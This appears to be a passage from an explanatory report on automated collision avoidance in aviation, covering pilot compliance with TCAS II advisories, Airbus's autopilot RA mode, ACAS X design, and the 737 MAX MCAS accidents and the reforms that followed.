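The radar study did not examine pilots' reasons, but Eurocontrol had asked pilots about them in 2017. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, reports 3,800 responses from 90 countries. About 36% of the pilots had received an RA in the previous five years. The analysts estimated that pilots fail to follow about 11% of RAs, which is close to the 10% that the lenient radar method classed as ignored or opposite. Pilots who respond too weakly probably believe they are following the RA, so a survey would miss them.

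In 45% of the cases where pilots did not follow an RA, they had seen the other aircraft and decided to rely on their eyes. In another 15%, pilots said the RA ended before they could respond, and in 11% they said they were too close to the ground. Eurocontrol accepted about 38% of the reasons as legitimate, including false RAs and conflicts with more urgent warnings. It did not accept visual contact as a legitimate reason. A pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and it is hard to judge from a cockpit whether a distant aircraft is climbing or descending. The other crew may also be manoeuvring on the assumption that both crews will follow their RAs.

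In November 2011 a Finnair crew kept descending despite a resolution advisory (RA) to climb, and later reported that they had the other aircraft in sight throughout. The other crew had begun to descend, as their RA required, and TCAS II had to reverse that RA to a climb. In June 2011 the crew of a Hahn Air business jet, both management pilots, followed a controller's instruction to descend during an RA to climb. Their aircraft passed 50 feet vertically and 0.6 miles horizontally from an airliner, and neither crew saw the other aircraft.

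Pilots' trust in their own eyes cannot fully explain their poor responses, since they did no better at high altitude, where other aircraft are harder to see. Above 29,000 feet, 20 of 28 responses to climb RAs were too weak by the strict method. Unfamiliarity seems a likely cause. Airline pilots fly most of each trip on autopilot, and an RA requires them to disconnect it within seconds, turn off their usual guidance display and steer the needle of the vertical speed indicator into a green band. Training also covers some RAs poorly. The survey found that pilots practise the ones that take them through the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time. It also found that pilots whose instructors give them RAs without warning tend to react better in real ones.

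Many pilots also have good reason to think an RA is unnecessary. About 65% of the RAs in the radar study were instructions to level off, and these typically arise when an aircraft is about to level off anyway. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute covers about 1,225 feet in 35 seconds. If the crew plan to stop 1,000 feet below another aircraft, as controllers often ask them to, TCAS II predicts that they will climb through its altitude, because its prediction doesn't account for the planned level-off. The crew may well continue to their assigned altitude and level off there.

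Airbus prevents many of these RAs with a function called TCAS Alert Prevention. When a traffic advisory sounds on an aircraft that is almost at its target altitude, the function makes the autopilot level off more gently. Like Auto GCAS's late pull-up, this reduces how often the equipment interrupts a pilot who already has a safe plan.

### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

In August 2009, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certified a mode that lets the autopilot fly RAs on the Airbus A380, according to Airbus' *EASA certifies new "Autopilot/Flight Director" TCAS mode for A380* (2009). A traffic advisory arms the mode. If an RA follows, the autopilot climbs or descends 200 feet a minute faster than the RA requires, or levels off if the RA calls for that. Once the other aircraft is no longer a threat, the autopilot flies at 1,000 feet a minute back towards the altitude the crew had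 selected.

The crew can leave the autopilot on and watch it, disconnect it and follow guidance bars on the main display, or go back to the standard manual procedure at any time. According to Flight International, the autopilot flies the avoidance maneuver unless the pilot overrides it. The aircraft therefore follows the RA even if the pilot does nothing, whereas other aircraft follow it only if the pilot acts.

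An Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories (RAs). Airbus presents this as proof of pilots' confidence but doesn't say how many RAs there were. At the rate in the European radar data, and assuming eight hours a flight, there would have been about 150, and probably fewer because long flights spend more time in quiet airspace. Leaving the autopilot on takes no effort, so the figure shows that few pilots objected strongly enough to intervene, which may be enough acceptance for a safety system.

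Resolution advisories (RAs) come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet, and most prove unnecessary. F-16 pilots would not tolerate such early intervention from Auto GCAS, which has to wait until the last 1.5 seconds. Airline pilots probably still accept automatic responses because the manoeuvre is gentle and the autopilot is usually flying already. Changing altitude by a few hundred feet at 0.25 g disrupts a crew far less than a sudden 5-g pull-up disrupts a fighter pilot in the middle of an attack.

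The mode spread slowly through the rest of the Airbus fleet. All A350s and A380s have it, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017, according to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. In the most recent published count, from September 2021, 33% of A330s and 31% of A320-family aircraft had it enabled. Those shares should be considerably higher now, because Airbus delivers every new aircraft with it. Some older aircraft had the necessary equipment in 2021, and their airlines only needed to activate the function. Pilot reluctance therefore cannot be the main reason for the slow spread.

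The radar study did not record which aircraft had the mode, so it can't show how much the mode helps. Pilots of the A320 family flew 61% of their RAs correctly, against 54% for the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900, but the study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing. Pilots of Embraer regional jets did best, at 72%.

### The four-second condition

SESAR, the European Union's air traffic research programme, simulated what would happen if other manufacturers' aircraft also responded to RAs automatically. Its *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011) covers simulated encounters in European airspace, including altimeter errors. The engineers varied how long the autopilot waited before responding and how hard it accelerated. They assumed that pilots without the automatic mode ignored 20% of RAs.

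They expressed the results as risk ratios, so lower is better. With every equipped pilot flying by hand, and those who responded doing so perfectly, the ratio was 0.323, so TCAS II removed about two-thirds of the risk. These are the results with the automatic mode on all TCAS-equipped aircraft and an acceleration of 0.25 g:

| Autopilot's delay | Pilots ignore as many RAs as before | No pilot ignores an RA |
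|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.303 | 0.116 |
| 4 seconds | 0.309 | 0.125 |
| 5 seconds | 0.330 | 0.155 |
| 7 seconds | 0.386 | 0.229 |

With a delay of four seconds, the autopilot's more accurate flying cuts the ratio by only 0.014. Having it fly the RAs that pilots would have ignored cuts the ratio by another 0.184. Almost all the benefit of automation in these simulations therefore comes from compliance. That benefit would be smaller in practice if pilots ignore closer to 10% of RAs, as the survey and the radar data suggest, or if the pilots who now ignore RAs would also disconnect the autopilot.

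The automatic mode can leave aircraft worse off than perfect manual flying if its delay is five seconds or more. Pilots are also allowed five seconds to respond to the first RA, but they are supposed to follow strengthened and reversed RAs within 2.5 seconds, and the simulated autopilot took as long over those as over the first. SESAR therefore recommended a delay of no more than four seconds. According to SKYbrary, the Airbus mode begins its manoeuvre within three to five seconds, so its slowest responses exceed that limit. The mode should still do more good than harm if it gets enough pilots to stop ignoring RAs, since even an autopilot with a seven-second delay reduced the risk when nobody ignored them.

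The engineers also tried a design that, like Auto GCAS, uses the speed of the autopilot to wait longer before acting. They delayed every RA by three seconds and had the autopilot respond two seconds after the RA. This cut the risk by about 60% compared with manual flying, almost as much as the best of the other designs, and removed many of the unnecessary RAs that crews get when they are about to level off.

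Waiting occasionally made the outcome worse. In one simulated encounter, the standard system issued an RA to descend, and the aircraft passed 1,200 feet apart. The delayed system made its choice three seconds later, when the aircraft were close enough in altitude to make climbing through the other's path possible, and it chose to climb. The other aircraft then began to climb as well, and they passed 50 feet apart. SESAR considered this kind of encounter rare.

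### What the pilots' federation asked for

IFALPA did not oppose automatic responses in its 2014 paper. It set conditions, and Airbus' mode meets most of them:

| IFALPA's condition | Airbus' mode |
|---|---|
| The pilot can disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre | Yes, at any time |
| The pilot can fly the RA by hand with guidance | Yes |
| The pilot gets a warning before any automatic change of path | A traffic advisory normally comes first and arms the mode |
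| The aircraft can return to its cleared path afterwards | It heads back to the selected altitude |
| No automatic manoeuvre below 1,500 feet above the ground | It follows TCAS II's own cut-off, about 1,000 feet |

IFALPA also asked for manoeuvres gentle enough not to injure people in the cabin, large enough to resolve the conflict and no larger than necessary. SESAR found that most of the autopilot's deviations from the assigned altitude were slightly larger than a perfect pilot's, because the autopilot adds a margin of 200 feet a minute. But it produced fewer deviations of more than 550 feet than realistic pilots, who sometimes overreact.

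The pilots' right to disconnect is the condition that matters most. A crew sometimes has information that TCAS II lacks, such as that the aircraft is stalling or about to hit a hill. But by SESAR's figures, most of the benefit of automatic RAs comes from those that pilots would otherwise have ignored, so each disconnection risks losing some of it. Eurocontrol counted about 38% of the reasons pilots gave in its survey for not following RAs as legitimate. A right to disconnect makes sense if pilots use it mostly for legitimate reasons. Airbus' 91% is encouraging, but it doesn't show why the other 9% disconnected or whether they then flew the RA by hand.

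IFALPA and the controllers' federation responded to the radar study by calling for better recurrent training. Training would help crews of aircraft without the autopilot mode, and crews with the mode also need it because the mode can fail. But pilots get RAs so seldom, and practise them so little, that training alone is unlikely to raise compliance with climb and descend RAs from a third to nearly all.

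### How ACAS X weighs an unneeded alert against a collision

Engineers wrote TCAS II's logic by hand, as a long set of rules and thresholds. To replace it, the FAA funded work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory on ACAS X, a family of systems whose logic is generated by computer optimisation. Its designers assign a penalty to each event they want to avoid. A near-collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has by far the largest penalty. Issuing an RA has a small penalty, and strengthening or reversing one adds to it.

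The computer describes each situation $s$ by the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time left and the RA now on display. For each possible action $a$, including staying silent, it adds the immediate cost $C$ to the average cost of the situations that could follow:

$$J(s) = \min_a \left[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J(s') \right]$$

Here $P$ is the probability of moving from one situation to another, given how pilots tend to respond and aircraft tend to move. The calculation works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet, one second at a time, and produces a large table of costs that the aircraft carries. In flight, the computer estimates the situation from its sensors, allows for their errors by averaging several nearby entries, and chooses the action with the lowest cost.

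A simplified example shows why the table often favours waiting. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an RA a penalty of 0.01. With 25 seconds left, an immediate RA leaves a 0.1% chance of a near-collision, so its expected penalty is 0.011. Waiting a second raises that chance to 0.15%, but there is a 60% chance that the other aircraft will have levelled off and no RA will be necessary. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.0015, or 0.0055, and the system issues no RA. With 15 seconds left and the aircraft still converging, the chance that the other aircraft levels off in the next second is only 10%, and waiting raises the risk of a near-collision from 0.2% to 0.6%. The expected penalty is now 0.012 for an immediate RA and 0.015 for waiting, so the system issues the RA.

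The penalties in this example imply that the designers would accept 100 unneeded alerts to prevent one near-collision. No calculation can settle whether that ratio is right. Designers adjust the penalties, simulate very large numbers of encounters and examine the results, but they must also consider pilots' willingness to follow RAs, which the simulations don't determine. If pilots start to ignore a system that alerts too often, the harm from an alert goes beyond annoyance.

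The optimisation also depends on how quickly the aircraft responds. A table for an autopilot that acts within two seconds should trigger alerts later than one for a pilot who takes five. SESAR's engineers did this more crudely by moving the threshold. American and European standards bodies published the standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in 2018. ACAS Xa gives crews the same kinds of RA as TCAS II and can coordinate with aircraft that still carry the older system.

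### A missing alert and false ones near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the jet's crew had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They received no resolution advisory (RA), because TCAS II does not issue RAs below about 900 feet when an aircraft is descending.

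An autopilot linked to TCAS II would have done nothing, because it acts only on RAs. IFALPA's proposed limit of 1,500 feet would have made the unprotected zone even larger. The autopilot also could not have helped if the pilot had already disconnected it, as pilots usually do when they turn to land by sight.

If TCAS II had been free to issue a climb RA, the jet would probably have cleared the helicopter with either the pilot or an autopilot flying the climb, provided the helicopter kept to its altitude. By the height formula above, a level aircraft that gets a climb RA 15 seconds before a collision gains about 210 feet if the pilot responds in five seconds, and 260 feet if an autopilot responds in three. These figures are optimistic because a landing jet has its wheels and flaps down and its engines need several seconds to build up thrust.

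The limit exists because aircraft near a runway are often close together on purpose. Without it, TCAS II could order a landing crew to climb because another aircraft was waiting to take off or landing alongside. Even with the limit, the NTSB found that nearby helicopters had triggered at least one RA a month at this airport from 2011 to 2024. Each RA could make a crew more used to them, but it was also a sign of the danger that led to the collision. Lowering the limit would add protection where the airport most needed it, but would also produce more of the alerts that pilots learn to discount.

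Just over a month later, on 1 March, several crews approaching the same airport received alerts about aircraft that did not exist. The FAA said some crews abandoned their approaches and others landed normally. Later that month, Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing anti-drone equipment, despite FAA warnings, on a frequency close to the one TCAS II uses.

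In this case, an automatic response would have obeyed the false resolution advisories (RAs). With the autopilot on and the mode armed, the aircraft would have begun to climb or descend within about five seconds. A crew flying by hand and following the rules would have done much the same, since they must follow an RA even if they can't see the other aircraft. Since May 2022, Airbus procedure has also required the crew to abandon the landing if they get a climb RA on final approach. The automatic mode would have made a difference only for pilots who doubted the RA and ignored it, which would have been the correct decision that day.

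The likely cost was some abandoned landings and extra work for controllers. TCAS II does not issue descend RAs below about 1,100 feet, so a false one should not have flown an aircraft into the ground. The greater danger was that the interference affected several aircraft at once. Each false manoeuvre takes an aircraft away from the altitude its controller expects, and near a busy airport that could bring it close to a real one. TCAS II would normally detect the real aircraft and adjust its instructions, but whatever creates false aircraft might also disrupt its tracking of real ones. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned that an attacker with suitable radio equipment could create false aircraft and trigger RAs. An estimate that treats false RAs as rare, independent accidents would miss both kinds of event. (How rare certifiers require false RAs to be is a matter for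 a later section.)

Pilots who distrusted RAs after March could point to a real failure, but if the false RAs were confined to a few hours of interference one morning, an RA on any other day was as trustworthy as before. It would help crews to learn quickly that interference had caused the alerts, as it helped F-16 pilots to learn why Auto GCAS had pulled up.

### What the rules require

European rules require crews to follow an RA immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. American rules let pilots depart from a controller's clearance to follow an RA. The most common reason pilots don't follow an RA is that they manoeuvre by sight instead. EASA issued a safety bulletin on this in 2013 and revised it as EASA's *ACAS II* (2020).

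Regulators allow the autopilot to fly resolution advisories but do not require airlines to use it. The European standards body EUROCAE has published minimum performance requirements for autopilots linked to TCAS II, and EASA has approved the Airbus mode, but each airline decides whether to activate it on older aircraft. An airline may therefore fly some aircraft with the mode and some without it. Airbus advises crews to check before each flight whether their aircraft has it, and to train for both procedures.

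## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic system that acted on a false reading

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX airliner so that the aircraft would handle as the safety rules require. MCAS was not a collision avoidance system, but it is relevant here because it moved the airliner's controls without any input from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019 it did so because of false sensor readings, and two airliners dived and crashed, killing 346 people. Engineers who count errors in collision avoidance would class these as erroneous activations that caused collisions where there had been no danger.

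### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. That changed how the aircraft behaves at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. US rules require the control column to become harder to pull as an aircraft nears a stall. On the MAX, the column felt too light in a few situations that are rare in airline flying, such as very tight turns and the approach to a stall, according to the FAA (2020).

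MCAS restored the feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot's column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels along the stabiliser's rear edge. Trim switches on the control wheel move the stabiliser itself. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. When the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took just over nine seconds.

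### One sensor and a command that repeated

A 737 MAX has a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that vane gave a false high reading, MCAS had no second reading to check it against.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. But if the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again, regardless of how far it had already moved the stabiliser. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches move the stabiliser at 0.2 degrees a second, more slowly than MCAS did, so undoing a full 2.5-degree movement took 12.5 seconds of continuous trimming. A pilot who held the switch for only eight seconds each time would undo 1.6 degrees, and after three rounds the stabiliser would be 2.7 degrees further nose-down than at the start.

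Pilots also lost a safeguard they might have relied on. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts an electric nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing disabled that function while MCAS was operating. (It had to, since MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling.)

Boeing did not expect airline crews to encounter MCAS in normal operation. By the base-rate formula in Section 1, almost any activation a crew did encounter would therefore be false. If an airliner needed MCAS once in 10 million flight hours and a vane read falsely high once in 100,000 hours, only about 1% of activations would be justified. A crew who knew about the system would have had good reason to doubt it.

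### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed poor stall behaviour at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to cover it. The controls have less effect at low speed, so MCAS needed a larger movement, and Boeing raised the limit on that movement to 2.5 degrees.

After the accidents, the FAA invited NASA and regulators from nine other jurisdictions to examine how it had certified the aircraft. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), shows that Boeing stopped updating its safety analysis at Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified Revision E. Boeing's engineers considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to repeat the analysis. They also did not regard MCAS as new, because a military tanker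 based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice the problem. It had delegated much of the certification to a unit of about 1,500 people within Boeing, with an FAA office of 45 people overseeing them. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but Boeing had scattered the description across several documents, and the reviewers doubted that anyone could have learned from them what inputs the system used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

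### Why Boeing rated a false activation "major"

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity grades. A major failure may reduce the crew's control or add to their workload, but it should not put the aircraft in serious danger.

That rating determined how thoroughly Boeing had to look for causes. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first accident, explains that only the two higher grades require a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what happens if each component fails. Such an analysis would have identified the reliance on a single vane. KNKT concluded that with a higher rating Boeing should have avoided relying on one sensor.

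A higher rating might not have been enough. The international reviewers found that Boeing did rate an MCAS failure one grade higher, as "hazardous", in some parts of the flight envelope, which meant the failure had to be rarer than one in 10 million. Boeing met that requirement by including a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 was enough. The reviewers thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. Including it also offered no protection against a vane that was already wrong at takeoff.

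Boeing's study of combined failures had a similar gap. It covered the worst case, in which one vane stopped working and the other gave a false reading, and estimated that its probability was extremely low. It did not cover a false reading from one vane alone, which happened on both accident flights.

### Four seconds

The "major" rating depended on pilots responding correctly. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing used, all consistent with FAA guidance:

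- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The guidance also called for test pilots to wait one second to represent recognising a fault and three more for reacting to it. Manufacturers came to treat those four seconds as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond. In that time MCAS moves the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

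The reviewers found no studies supporting the four-second assumption. The three-second figure dates back at least to FAA guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and what to do about it. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took much longer to respond than the guidance assumes, even to abnormal events they were expecting. FAA studies of private pilots found that some took minutes. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

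Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall, and corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which triggers further alerts. No pilot in the tests had to notice the moving stabiliser amid these other effects. The investigators' accounts differ on how far the simulated stabiliser moved. The NTSB reports that the tests covered a false activation up to the system's maximum, while KNKT says that no test let the stabiliser reach 2.5 degrees. Both could be right if the pilots always stopped the movement before it got that far.

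Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully re-trim the aircraft after each one.

### What pilots had been told

The draft operating manual described MCAS, but Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing reasoned that the system was automatic, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser would deal with any fault. In that procedure, the pilots disengage the autopilot, flip two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and trim by turning a wheel by hand.

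The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed therefore did not fully understand MCAS. The FAA had worried that the many small differences between the MAX and the NG might together require more training. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require it to consider cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016. The Ethiopian captain, who had more than 8,000 flying hours, prepared for the MAX with computer-based training, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

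An alert that the two vanes disagreed would have helped. Boeing had meant every MAX to have one, but by mistake it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display.

### Lion Air 610

In October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left vane sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, so it read about 21 degrees too high.

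On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker started at takeoff and MCAS began pushing the nose down once the flaps were up. After this had happened several times, the captain noticed the stabiliser moving and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. The captain then switched the motor back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew continued to Jakarta, trimming by hand with the stick shaker still active. Their report to the engineers left out most of this, and KNKT found no sign on the cockpit voice recording that the next crew had discussed the aircraft's earlier problems.

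The same aircraft took off as flight 610 on 29 October with the same fault. The first automatic movement lasted ten seconds, long enough to reach the limit. The crew trimmed back, and MCAS acted again. They then lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating, but they had no way of knowing why the trouble had stopped. After they raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it until the last few times, when they trimmed back too little. The force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, when the regulatory limit was 75, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

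Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. They first pulled on the column, as most pilots would when the nose drops, but did not consistently trim the force away as Boeing had assumed they would. Boeing had reasoned that the column alone could counter MCAS. In a simulator test that December, investigators and Boeing found that after two MCAS activations without re-trimming, the column became too heavy to move.

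The automatic system was only partly to blame for the Lion Air crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors. The first officer was slow to find the right checklist, a weakness that had already shown up in training, and the previous crew had saved the same aircraft with the same fault. But the previous captain had talked to the engineer about the replaced sensor before takeoff and had an extra pilot in the cockpit to help, and the system still activated several times before he worked out what was wrong. A safety assessment has to cover the crews that airlines actually employ, including the weaker ones.

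The FAA was more optimistic at the time. It took the previous flight as evidence that an average crew with no warning could work out the problem using existing procedures, although only two crews had by then encountered the fault and one of them had crashed. On 7 November it ordered airlines to add the symptoms of a false reading to the flight manual and to tell crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

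### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019 the left angle-of-attack reading on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, and the left and right airspeed readings differed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of this movement, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the captain fully reversed the second movement. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the FAA's order required.

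The stabiliser was still well out of position, and with its motor disconnected the crew could move it only with the hand wheel. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and gets further out of trim. The reviewers later urged the FAA to stress that pilots should trim back electrically before disconnecting the motor. About 32 seconds before impact the recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, so the crew had evidently reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

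This crew had the procedure that the Lion Air crew lacked, but it worked safely only if they re-trimmed first and completed every step quickly, while also dealing with several other alerts. Countries grounded the MAX within days of the crash.

### What Boeing had to change

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a review of more than 20 months. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the new software mandatory.

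| Change | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both vanes and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | One false reading could trigger it |
| One activation for each time the angle of attack rises too high | Repeated commands added up |
| MCAS stops while the elevators can still control the aircraft | The column could become too weak to hold the nose up |
| The two flight control computers check each other's stabiliser commands | A computer fault could move the stabiliser, and safety depended on a quick response |
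| The alert for disagreeing vanes works on every aircraft | Crews and engineers could not easily trace the fault |
| Eight new or revised procedures, and training that covers MCAS | Pilots did not know about the system |
| Extra checks on repaired sensors, and a test of both sensors on every aircraft | A wrongly calibrated sensor could enter service |

The first change would have prevented the activations on both accident flights, since the vanes' readings differed by about 21 degrees on one flight and 59 degrees on the other. It would not help if both vanes were wrong by similar amounts, for example because one workshop had made the same mistake on both. The next two changes cover that case by limiting what a false activation can do.

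Comparing two angle-of-attack vanes can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the new MCAS stops working when they disagree. This matters little, because Boeing had rated the loss of MCAS as minor. Auto GCAS goes to standby for much the same reason, following its designers' rule of first doing no harm, but the F-16 pilot then loses its protection against a crash.

In its review, the FAA also stopped relying on the four-second assumption for this system. It required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. This is stricter than just improving the estimate of response times. The case for automatic collision avoidance in light aircraft partly rests on a similar assumption, that a pilot in clear daylight will notice a false takeover and correct it. Testing that assumption would require surprising ordinary pilots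 with the whole failure, including the alerts.

### Pilot-response assumptions since the accidents

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which includes four provisions that each match something that went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves an airliner's critical controls or changes its path without a command from the crew. The FAA must itself check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it can delegate approval of that feature. The act also told the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant changes to existing airliners use realistic pilot response times, and that manufacturers update these assessments when the design changes.

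The act also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not certified the last two versions of the MAX by then, and Congress lifted the deadline for them on the condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for crews to silence a false stick shaker.

Boeing had used guidance on safety assessments that dated from 1988. An advisory group proposed a replacement in 2001, but the FAA did not issue one until August 2024. The new guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has sections on how manufacturers should justify their assumptions and on action by the flight crew.

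The older response times have lasted longer. FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, which lists current guidance, includes the two circulars that the reviewers criticised for those times. The list may be out of date, since it also includes the 1988 safety guidance.

The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop proper methods for checking how pilots respond to failures, and manufacturers have done some of that work themselves. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents and made 15 of its own, including some on pilot response time. According to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, the group published a method for predicting crew errors in December 2024 and a guide to choosing representative pilots for tests in December 2025. The guide addresses one weakness in Boeing's simulator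 work, which relied on test pilots. These are an industry body's recommendations, so manufacturers are free to use other methods.

Research on alerts has moved more slowly. The NTSB had also called for cockpit systems that tell pilots which action to take first when several alerts sound at once. Five years later, an advisory subcommittee was still urging the FAA to begin the research (FAA, 2024).

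### What happened to pilots' trust

There is little direct evidence of how much 737 MAX pilots trust MCAS. No one seems to have followed them year by year as researchers followed F-16 pilots. Researchers also can't measure distrust by counting how often pilots turn MCAS off, because it has no off switch of its own. The cutout switches that stop it also disconnect the pilots' electric trim, so a pilot who doubted MCAS would be at a serious disadvantage flying without it.

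In 2019 the union representing Southwest Airlines pilots sued Boeing, alleging that the company had misled pilots about the MAX. The union was seeking pay its members had lost during the grounding, so the suit is only partly evidence of distrust. It was also about what Boeing had told pilots, so it is weak evidence of whether they object to automatic systems moving the controls.

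## Light aircraft: tests of protection and unwanted takeovers

Private pilots can reject an automatic system more easily than airline pilots can. US rules do not require terrain warning equipment on small private aircraft, so most owners would have to choose to buy an automatic version and then leave it on. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in US general aviation, which is mostly private flying. Fitting it to every aircraft would save about 110 lives a year. The estimate covers nearly all CFIT accidents, about half of those in which a pilot strays into cloud, and some in which the pilot loses control.

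### From fighters to a Cessna

Engineers from NASA and the Air Force first adapted ground collision avoidance to small drones (Sorokowski, Skoog et al., 2015, *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations and Flight Test*). By 2018 NASA was working to bring it to light aircraft (Kamlet, 2018, *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation*). The software is now part of the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a NASA package of safety monitors designed mainly for drones. The FAA paid the University of Tulsa and Blackbird Aerospace, a California company, to evaluate it separately.

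A fighter can climb steeply enough to need only one escape maneuver. According to the FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, slower, less powerful aircraft need at least three: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The Air Force's test pilot school has also flown a heavy-aircraft system with several escape maneuvers, which Trombetta (2016) describes in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*.

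EVAA predicts about 20 seconds of flight along each escape path and widens the path with distance to allow for growing errors. It rules out an escape if the widened path comes within 50 feet of the terrain on its map, and takes over when it is about to rule out the last one. Compressing the map always rounds ground heights up, typically by about 15 feet in the area the Tulsa team studied.

An ordinary certified autopilot then flies the escape, usually at less than 2 g. This avoids the cost of new machinery, and the autopilot's limits restrict how violently a false command can move the aircraft. But many autopilots have minimum heights. The manual for one Garmin model in a Piper Cherokee requires the pilot to disengage it below 800 feet, or 200 feet on an approach, and a system that prevents ground collisions has to work lower than that. LeClair and colleagues, who wrote Blackbird's report,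 think manufacturers could relax these minimum heights for emergencies after suitable tests.

They also recommend that the autopilot keep climbing on the same heading until the pilot disconnects it, because a private pilot may still be disoriented after the escape.

### Why a gentle escape has to start early

Suppose a light aircraft is flying level at 100 knots towards a steep ridge that rises 300 m above it. It can gain about 60 m by slowing to 75 knots. If its engine can lift it at 3.5 metres per second after that, it needs more than a minute to climb over the ridge. Turning away is much quicker. The distance it needs is roughly the radius of the turn, which depends on its speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$:

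$$r = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

At 35 degrees of bank, the angle the Tulsa team used to test its autopilot, a light aircraft's turn radius is about 385 m, or 7.5 seconds of flight. An F-16 in a 5-g turn at 490 knots has a radius of about 1,300 m. A light aircraft can therefore wait far longer before acting if it turns than if it climbs straight ahead.

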